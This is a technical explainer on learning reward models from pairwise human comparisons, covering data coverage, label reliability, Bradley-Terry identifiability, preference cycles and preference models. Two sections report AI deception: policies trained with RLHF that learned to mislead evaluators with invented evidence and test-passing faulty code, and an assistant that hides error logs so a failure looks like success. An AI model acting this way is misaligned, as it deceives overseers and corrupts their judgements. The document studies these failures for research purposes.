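In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) distinguish two properties that determine how quickly a reward model learns to rank responses. One is the margin, which is the difference between two responses' true scores. The model ranks the two responses correctly if the error in its estimate of this difference is smaller than the margin.

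Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the responses that matter at test time. If people compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two groups, the labels can't show whether A is better than C. Formally, take any two score functions f and g that the reward model could represent. Connectivity, written λ, is the smallest possible value of

(average squared disagreement between f and g about the score gaps of compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test responses).

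A low value means that two reward models could agree on nearly all the training pairs and still score the test responses quite differently.

With a single prompt and m responses, λ is m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, a standard matrix for measuring how well connected a network is. In the earlier example, with 999 comparisons of A with B and one of B with C, λ is 0.0045. Splitting the same 1,000 comparisons evenly between those two pairs raises it to 1.5, and splitting them evenly among all three possible pairs raises it to 3.

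The expected squared error in the fitted gaps is at most a complexity term divided by λ. Pukdee and colleagues combine this with the margin to get a lower limit on ranking accuracy:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k²λ),

for any positive k, where D is a constant. The complexity term falls as the number of comparisons grows and rises with the flexibility of the reward model.

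The experiments tested these ideas on 16 synthetic items, using small neural networks both to generate the true scores and to learn them. One experiment kept the order of the responses but spaced their scores evenly, which enlarged the smallest margins. Accuracy rose substantially when comparisons were scarce, with the largest gains on pairs that had been nearly tied.

Another experiment varied how good the losing responses usually were. Connectivity was low when they were either very easy or very hard to beat. Low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losing responses to maximise connectivity helped when margins were large, but not when margins were too small for the networks to learn the order.

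Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models on real data, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all four on prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, relabeled by a Skywork reward model. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset, and SHP contains pairs of Reddit replies.

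| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat both safety-oriented datasets, possibly because of its higher connectivity. A comparison of four datasets isn't enough to establish that, since they also differ in label quality and subject matter. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite much lower connectivity, and UltraFeedback benefited from matching the test set. The margins in the table are also estimates from the fitted reward models, because the true margins are unknown.

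Pairs with a moderate difference in quality are more useful than extreme contrasts. Pairing excellent responses with terrible ones gives larger margins, but the labels are easy to predict and therefore contain little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label provides about a score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. At a gap of 1 point, this is 79% of its value at a tie, and at a gap of 5 it is about 1/38. Moderate pairs also test the distinctions that will matter once training has removed the policy's worst behaviors.

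### Rankings and repeated prompts

Labellers can also rank several responses at once. The usual model for this is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry. It treats the labeller as picking the best of K responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its score.

A team can fit this model to whole rankings or split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and use the ordinary logistic loss, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the true weights, and that both produce a good policy when combined with pessimism if the data has adequate coverage. Fitting whole rankings makes better use of large datasets. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, it had smaller errors than splitting, especially with nine responses per ranking rather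 than four.

In their bound for the split method, n is the number of rankings, not pairs, so the 36 pairs cut from one ranking of nine responses count as one observation. The pairs aren't independent, because a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking can contain at most about 18.5 bits of information, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could contain.

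The same labeller usually judges all the pairs from a prompt, so a misreading of the prompt can affect every pair. Each of the nine responses also appears in eight pairs, which makes it easier for the reward model to memorise details of individual responses. Ouyang and colleagues avoided the resulting overfitting by putting all the pairs from a prompt into a single training batch. Pairs from one prompt should also never appear in both the training set and the test set, because the overlap would make the reward model look more accurate than it is.

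### Measuring a dataset before relying on it

Shen and colleagues tested how accuracy grows with dataset size and proposed two other measures for comparing preference datasets. The first, noise invariance, is how much accuracy a reward model keeps when researchers deliberately reverse some of its training labels. With 30% of labels reversed, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and the size of the model.

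Randomly reversing labels mostly weakens preferences without changing their direction. If people prefer A 88% of the time, reversing 30% of the labels reduces this to 65%, which still favours A. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in the reward models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as noise increased.

A reward model that keeps only 79% of its peak accuracy, the low end of that range, can be little better than guessing. If its peak accuracy were 70%, it would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 79% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, and the predictions of reward models trained on that dataset also moved towards 50% faster than most. Shen and colleagues suspect that the dataset's labels were noisier to begin with.

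The other measure is information content, which the researchers estimated from the similarity between the two responses in a pair. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 as highly informative. A reward model with 350 million parameters often learned more from these pairs than from a random sample of the same size. For models with a billion parameters or more, the choice of pairs made little difference.

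So filtering by similarity alone probably won't help the team's 9-billion-parameter model much. Two responses can use very different words and be equally good, or they can differ only in a wrong number that makes one useless.

### A checklist for 20,000 comparisons

- Write the responses with the team's own starting policy, on prompts that resemble the ones it will receive in use.
- Generate several candidates per prompt and choose one pair from them. Extra candidates cost only computing time.
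- Remove near-duplicates, but don't always pair the best-looking candidate with the worst.
- Check coverage before paying for labels. Σ depends only on the responses, so the team can compare the variation within its chosen pairs to the variation among all the candidates, perhaps along the 100 feature directions where the candidates differ most. Where the pairs vary too little, it can swap in others. (Choosing pairs by the reward model's own uncertainty would require some labels first.)
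- Count the unusual kinds of response, such as refusals, tables or very long answers. A kind that appears in only one or two comparisons could get a high score by luck. Fifty comparisons would be enough to settle a 73% preference, but not a close one.
- Include some responses of the kind that training will favour. The team could use a public reward model to pick the best of 16 candidates for perhaps a tenth of the pairs. The data would still be offline, because the starting policy wrote every response.
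- Choose the test comparisons by prompt, before any training begins.
- Save the feature vectors of all the compared responses, so that the team can later identify high-scoring responses that the data barely cover.

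## How far the labels can be trusted

Two people judging the same pair of responses usually agree between 60% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing. Many of the team's 20,000 labels would therefore be different if someone else had judged the pairs.

Projects measure agreement in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues gave some pairs of summaries to several labellers and labelled a subset themselves. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the labellers who produced their training data, and then among a second group who had not taken the screening test. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by how well they wrote, and only afterwards compared the crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic researchers on about 320 test pairs.

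Two newer projects report similar figures. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, collected four judgements per pair from annotators with university degrees who had passed a test on easy pairs. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, checked human agreement on 300 random samples but left some out of the calculation.

| Source | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
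|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | labellers with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | screened labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |
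| *HREF* | each annotator with the others | 60% to 74%, depending on the task |
| *TaP* | annotators with each other | nearly 80% |

Agreement depends heavily on which pairs people compare. In the summary project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers and hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers and easiest pairs. The hardest pairs contained two summaries from the same trained policy. In an offline project, both responses come from the same starting policy, so agreement will probably be towards the lower end.

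Reported reliability is much higher for some datasets because disagreement was removed first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 samples. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five annotators rated each sample on a six-point scale. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded the sample if even those were far apart. The kappa therefore describes the cleaned dataset and can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

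### The highest accuracy a reward model can reach

Suppose every labeller picks the worse response with the same probability e, and their mistakes are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

If agreement is 73%, the label error rate e is about 16%. Even a reward model that always identified the better response would then match a single label only about 84% of the time.

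The true ceiling is probably below 84%, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose labellers always agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They agree 73% of the time, but no reward model can predict the random choices better than chance, so the ceiling is also 73%. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs with 73% agreement gives a ceiling between 73% and 84%. The Bradley-Terry model implies such a mixture, since labellers disagree more often when two scores are close.

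A reward model's accuracy may therefore be quite good even if it looks poor. The InstructGPT reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose data trained them, and 69.6% of the choices made by other labellers. The first figure is almost the same as the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. If all pairs were equally hard, a reward model with 72.4% accuracy would identify the better response about 83% of the time, roughly as often as a labeller does.

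This reasoning breaks down when labellers make the same mistakes. If they all believe a confidently stated falsehood, they agree completely, and a reward model can match every label while being wrong every time. The ceiling limits only how well a reward model can predict labels, whether or not those labels are right. The formula also doesn't apply to the 63% from Anthropic, because researchers and crowdworkers may have different error rates, or to cases where labellers have different tastes. On open-ended prompts, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found pairs for which people's answers were spread almost evenly over all the options.

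### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Having several people judge the same pair reduces random errors. If each labeller errs independently 16% of the time, a majority of three errs 7% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues tried this on part of their data, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% or so that the equal-error calculation predicts. They usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. That makes sense for training, because the reward model already averages over similar pairs. Repeated labels are more useful in the test set, where they raise the ceiling on measured accuracy.

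Discarding suspicious labels doesn't always improve the reward model. In the summary project, leaving out workers with poor agreement didn't help, and low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. The filtering in Skywork-Reward-V2 worked much better, possibly because it checked labels against human-verified examples, whereas disagreement between two labellers doesn't show which of them is wrong.

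Collecting more labels doesn't correct systematic errors, because these push many labels in the same direction. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred responses that contained web links, even when the links didn't work. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, but hadn't expected them to check many facts. If 60% of labellers prefer a response with an invented link, a majority vote of three labellers will favour it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 will favour it about 98% of the time.

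The instructions given to labellers can also affect every label. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Some of the training labels were therefore wrong by the evaluation standard, even if the labellers had followed their instructions perfectly. Labellers' standards can also drift during a project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a supervised model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and found that the proportion won by each kind stayed roughly constant.

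### When the difference is hard to see

Some errors come from lack of attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing response A over response B as

ℓ = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the score gap that a labeller would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, determines how strongly that gap affects the choice. The term η covers influences unrelated to the gap, such as which response appears first. The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with rescaled scores.

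A nearly even vote can mean that two responses are close in quality or that the difference is hard to see. If two poems differ by 0.2 points and β is 1, people choose the better one 55% of the time. If two long proofs differ by 2 points because one contains a fatal mistake, but the mistake is hard to find and β is 0.1, people also choose the better one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives both pairs a gap of 0.2. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the true gap from attention and the other influences, however many labels a team collects.

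Low attention also makes labels less informative. With η at zero, finding out which response is better with an error rate of at most α takes at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²Δ²)

labels. For the two proofs and an error rate of 5%, this comes to at least 81 labels. Halving β to 0.05 raises it to 324. With β at 1, a majority vote of three labellers would be enough.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose correctly on every pair. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice the difference between B and C and choose B 88% of the time, but they choose A only 60% of the time against either B or C. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98 and B 1.11, so a policy trained on these scores would prefer B.

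If better working conditions doubled β, each label on a hard pair would carry about as much information as four do now. Then 10,000 careful labels could contain twice as much information about those pairs as 20,000 hurried ones. But nobody has measured β for the team's kind of labelling, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The direct evidence on attention comes from a simpler task. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference in closeness was known, and its effect on choices varied by a factor of six across people. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice provided almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time provided 0.035 bits. Looking at one bar for an extra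 second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

Response times are easy to record, but they may be harder to interpret for text than for the bar task, where choices were slower when the differences were small. A labeller who doesn't notice a false claim in a text may choose quickly, which would make the comparison look easy.

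### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

Labelling mistakes matter more once a policy trains on them, because training reinforces whatever the labellers failed to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs. The researchers trained each model with PPO, and human evaluators judged its output before and after training. The evaluators had 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program and were paid more for correct judgements.

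Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table below shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
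| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained policies invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

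Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that paper's code. The reward models for the question-answering task were never given the passage, so they couldn't check an answer against it. The policy received only a short opening extract, which lacked the information needed to answer about 87% of the questions. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

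The original researchers stood by their claim in a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either, and that many developers shorten their inputs.

The human results still show that these policies became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. But the policies had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that policies trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. The practical lesson for the team is to give both the policy and the reward model all the material needed to judge a response.

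### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Even a careful labeller can't judge what they can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 point and a failed one −1. The labeller sees only the log, and believes that an installation with no errors in its log has an 80% chance of having succeeded. A failure with its errors hidden then looks worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, while a failure with visible errors looks worth −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller prefers the hidden failure 83% of the time, although the two outcomes are equally bad.

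In the general version, a labeller sees observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about what really happened, s. If G(s) is the true value of s, ordinary RLHF learns the score

G_obs(s) = average of G(s′) over the labeller's belief B(s′ | o),

where o is what the labeller sees when s happens. With unlimited comparisons the fit recovers this score up to a constant, so more labels don't help. Training then favours behaviour that looks good to the labeller.

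Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is worse than the best possible policy, it has at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes labellers overestimate its performance more than they would overestimate the best policy's. The other is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to correct an unfavourable impression, for example by filling a log with unnecessary detail. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the labeller.

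If developers know what labellers believe, they can account for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. This sometimes identifies the true values up to a constant, and it improved results in small experiments. In other cases, different true values would produce identical labels, so no analysis can tell them apart. A chat labeller who never runs the code or opens the sources is in a similar position to the person reading the log. Giving the labeller the test results is probably easier than modelling what they would have guessed.

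### Help, time and expertise

There is some evidence that help improves labels. When Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways, language models guided by human-checked examples of similar pairs matched the verified labels better than language models alone or unaided people did. The verified labels came from annotators who had used similar tools, so the comparison may favour assisted labelling. Wen and colleagues note that most research on helping evaluators, for example with written critiques or debates between models, hadn't tested whether the help exposes subtle and misleading errors.

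The evidence for longer review is indirect. Researchers in the summary project agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. Discussion probably exposed details that one of them had missed. It also made their judgements dependent on each other, so some of the extra agreement could have come from one person giving way to the other.

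Expert labellers seem most useful where ordinary labellers can't recognise a mistake. Wang and colleagues required labellers to have relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code. Their best reward models scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two difficult benchmarks. But their dataset also had new prompts and strict filtering, and they didn't compare experts with non-experts on the same pairs, so the improvement may not be due to expertise alone. Screening labellers doesn't guarantee higher agreement, as the InstructGPT figures show.

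The team can check its labels fairly cheaply for mistakes that labellers share. Having a second person label 300 of the pairs would measure agreement to within about 5 percentage points. The team could then choose 100 pairs on which both labellers agreed, leaving out near ties, and ask an expert to review them without a time limit. If each labeller erred independently 16% of the time, only about 3 or 4 of those 100 agreed labels should be wrong. If the expert finds 15 wrong labels, the labellers are probably making the same mistakes, and the team should improve the instructions or give them better tools before buying more labels.

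## What the fitted scores mean

Even unlimited comparisons from perfectly careful labellers would not determine a unique score for each response. A Bradley-Terry model predicts preferences using only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 40 from every score for another would not change any prediction.

Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. If a recipe scores 3 and a proof scores −1, the recipe may still answer its prompt less well than the proof answers its own. A trained reward model gives each prompt some offset, but the offset comes from the model's starting weights and from features that prompts share, and the labels don't correct it. A rule such as "hide any response that scores below zero" would be arbitrarily stricter on some prompts than on others. Comparing two policies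 by their average scores is valid only if both are tested on the same prompts, so that the offsets cancel. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt also removes the offset, and the difference is the predicted log-odds that the response would be preferred to the reference.

The offsets do no harm in policy training. The policy that maximises the reward with a KL penalty of strength β is

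π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding a constant c to every score for the prompt multiplies both the top and the bottom by exp(c/β), so the policy stays the same. Best-of-N sampling is unaffected too, since it only ranks responses to one prompt.

### The noise sets the scale

The size of the gaps between fitted scores depends on how noisy the choices are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each labeller adds a personal bias to the value of each response and always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the choices of randomly drawn labellers follow the formula. One point of score then equals about 0.55 standard deviations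 of the difference between the biases.

The same choices would give different scores under a different assumption about the biases. On the logistic scale, the score gap for a 99.9% preference is 6.9 times as large as the gap for a 73% preference. If the biases followed a normal distribution, the ratio would be 5.0.

The size of the gaps between fitted scores affects how strong the KL penalty, β, should be. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the starting policy, people choose the better one 73% of the time, and β is 0.5. The ideal policy then writes the better response 7.4 times as often as the other. If noisier labellers choose it only 62% of the time, the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.5, and the ratio falls to 2.7. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β, so the team can't safely copy a value of β from a project with different labellers.

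### Which ambiguities are harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what unlimited data of various kinds can determine about a reward. The paper groups together all the reward functions that would produce identical data. The data are good enough for a purpose if every function in the group gives the same result for that purpose. The setting is more general than chat, because an agent takes many steps and collects a reward at each one.

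Suppose labellers compare whole sequences of steps, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known noise level. Potential shaping moves reward from the steps that leave a state to the steps that enter it. It doesn't affect the labellers' choices, because it changes a sequence's total reward only by an amount that depends on its starting state. The comparisons therefore leave the reward ambiguous, but this is harmless because potential shaping never changes which policy is best. Chat is a special case in which the prompt is the starting state and the response is a single step, so the ambiguity is just a reward offset for each prompt.

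Perfectly consistent labellers provide less information than noisy ones, because if people always pick the better sequence, their choices show the order of the sequences but not the size of the gaps between them. If people always prefer outcome A to B and B to C, the values 2, 1.5 and 0 fit their choices as well as 2, 0.5 and 0 do. But a robot choosing between a certain B and an even chance of A or C should take B under the first set of values and gamble under the second.

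| Change to the reward | Can comparisons detect it? | Does it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to all responses to one prompt | No | No |
| Move reward between steps by potential shaping | No, if people compare whole sequences | No |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Only if the noise level is known | Only with a KL penalty |
| Stretch some gaps more than others but keep the order | Only through the assumed form of the noise | Yes, with a KL penalty or uncertain outcomes |
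| Change the reward for steps that are impossible in training | No | Not in training, but perhaps elsewhere |

Comparing short fragments of behaviour can remove more of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible step. This result depends on some unusual comparisons, such as whether one step is better than no step at all. If labellers only compare fragments of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change their choices, but it can change the best policy. For example, if an episode can end early, a large positive constant makes it worthwhile to prolong the episode.

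A learned reward can also fail when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that some data, including expert demonstrations, may not constrain the reward at all wherever the new environment behaves differently. Comparisons are safer in this respect, but they still don't determine the reward for anything that could not happen during training.

These results assume that the labellers' noise has exactly the form used in the fit, and that people judge each pair many times. The team will have only one label per pair, so its reward model can estimate noise only by treating similar pairs as repeats of the same pair.

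### When a single score can fit the choices

Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Both log-odds are 1, so A's score must be 2 points above C's, and people should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 80% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs, even though the majorities agree on the order A, B, C.

Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds of choosing A over B. For three responses, the Bradley-Terry model requires

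ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0.

Xing proves that exact scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.39 = 0.61, so no exact scores exist. When exact scores do exist, they are unique up to a constant, provided the comparisons link all the responses.

A weaker requirement is that the response most labellers prefer in each pair gets the higher score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that this fails only when the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles arise under mild conditions when labellers have different tastes, even if each labeller ranks the responses consistently.

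The team's data cannot test this condition because they have only one pair per prompt and so contain no cycles of responses. A test would require many labels on all three pairs from a trio of responses. If preferences are nearly even, it would take about 190 labels per pair, or almost 600 for a single trio, for a log-odds sum of 0.5 to be two standard errors from zero.

Pukdee and colleagues describe another way to recognise suitable data. The Bradley-Terry model holds if the winning and losing responses to each prompt are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The score is then

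r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)].

Some teams make artificial preference pairs by taking the winner from a strong language model and the loser from a weak one. If the two responses are sampled independently, a Bradley-Terry model can fit such data perfectly, but its score only measures which model probably wrote the response. A response that the strong model is 20 times as likely to write as the weak one scores 3, whether or not anyone would prefer it. If teams instead make the winner by editing the loser, the two responses are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues regard strong dependence of this kind as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

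### What the fit finds when no scores are exact

Training lowers the logistic loss whether or not exact scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the average loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

the average over compared pairs of KL(true choice probability, predicted choice probability).

This is the same KL divergence that measures how far a policy moves, applied here to a choice between two options. The average weights each pair by how often people compared it, so the fit is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data overall, and it matches best where comparisons are most frequent. If some set of scores matches the preferences exactly, the fit recovers it. Otherwise, the scores depend on which pairs the team chose to compare, and more labels on the same mixture of pairs won't remove that dependence.

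Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice probabilities for 16 synthetic items so that no set of scores could match them exactly, while keeping the closest set of scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the reward model came close to those scores on both the original and the altered data. But its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the altered data, compared with 2.8 points on the original.

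Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when a project collects data in rounds, the mixture of pairs changes as the policy changes. The best-fitting scores then shift even if people's preferences don't, so the team has to fit the reward model again.

### A fit that puts the wrong response first

In Xing's example of uneven attention, the fit ranks B above A, even though the true order is A, B, C and most people choose correctly on every pair. The reason is easier to see with smaller log-odds. The results below use the same true order and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair.

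| Pair | Share choosing the first | Log-odds | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52.5% | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| A over C | 52.5% | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| B over C | 62.2% | 0.5 | 0.33 |

When log-odds are small, the Bradley-Terry fit is almost a least-squares fit. With three equally compared responses, each response's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other two, divided by three. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C. Then A scores (0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.07, B scores (−0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.13, and C scores −0.20. B scores higher than A despite narrowly losing to it, because B beats C by a wider margin. The log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.5, but differences between scores must sum to zero. The fit spreads this error evenly, so each gap between scores differs from the corresponding log-odds by 0.17.

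Changing how often people compare each pair can reverse the result again. If the team compares A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit puts A first. If the team never compares B with C, the remaining log-odds form no cycle, and the fit matches them exactly.

B's higher score is a mistake if a team wants the response people would prefer after considering everything relevant. But a team that judges its policy by win rate against a varied starting policy might reasonably want B. Against an opponent that writes A, B and C equally often, B wins 53.2% of the time and A wins 51.7%, counting a tie as half a win.

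### Cycles in real votes

Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and any pair of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Random variation produces some apparent cycles even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. To allow for this, Xing fitted the model, used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and measured how much of the variation in log-odds was cyclic. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. It was 4.2% in the real votes, and a share at least that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

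A single score per model doesn't fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. The corrected figure corresponds to a typical error of about 0.08 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% prediction into 52%. The evidence for a misfit also depends partly on how ties are counted, since they made up 31% of the votes. Counting each tie as half a win for each side weakened the evidence to p = 0.06.

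The test covers language models, using votes pooled across many prompts and people. Pooling can create cycles that no individual has, and it can hide cycles that exist on particular prompts. The team's reward model has to score different responses to one prompt, and the result doesn't show how well a single score fits preferences among those responses.

Labels from AI judges give some evidence about single prompts. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o's preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) in 4.7% of the testable trios, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. These figures don't refute the Bradley-Terry model, because each comes from single judgements, which can form cycles by chance. A judge that picked at random would produce a cycle in 25% of trios.

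### Models that compare two responses directly

A reward model can avoid the cycle condition by taking both responses as input and predicting which one people would choose. Munos and colleagues call this a preference model. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other pairs people compared.

Without scores, however, there may be no best response to aim for. Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In Xing's example, this policy always writes A, since A beats both other responses. If each of the three responses beat one of the others and lost to the other, the policy would write each of them some of the time.

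Average score and win rate can disagree even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy's responses score 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while another's always score 0.5. The first policy has twice the average score, but the second wins 56% of comparisons between them. Training on win probabilities, as Asghari and colleagues did, reduces the influence of rare, very high scores.

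Training towards the equilibrium requires an opponent. In the main method of Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a blend of the current and starting policies. The current policy and the opponent each write a response, and the reward is the predicted chance that the current policy's response wins, minus one half, with a KL penalty. On a summarisation task judged by a large language model, the best of 12 versions beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Only five of the 12 won more than half the time, and the version that trained only against the starting policy won 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues did not fully tune the methods, and they caution against treating the experiment as a fair comparison because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

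A preference model also takes much more computation when there are many candidates. Scoring 64 responses takes 64 runs of a reward model, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 runs of a preference model. The preference model's prediction can change with the order of the two responses in its input, and checking both orders doubles the number of runs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduced the cost to one run per response. Their general preference model gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, A has the numbers (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds of choosing A are

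a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

A preference model can give each response two numbers instead of a single score, and calculate the log-odds that response a beats response b as a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If the second number is always 1, this becomes a₁ − b₁, the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap. Two numbers can also represent cycles. If three responses are points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of preferences among a limited number of responses.

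On cyclic preferences that the researchers constructed, the general model was right 100% of the time, while Bradley-Terry reward models were right 50% to 63% of the time. On the RewardBench benchmark, the general model scored 7.4 percentage points higher with a 2-billion-parameter network but only 1.3 points higher with 8 billion parameters, and both figures use the best of several list lengths. The benefit for policies was less clear. After three rounds of training against the 8-billion-parameter versions, the policy from the general model had a slightly higher win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark (41.6% against 40.9%). However, its responses were about a fifth longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower (39.5% against 42.6%).

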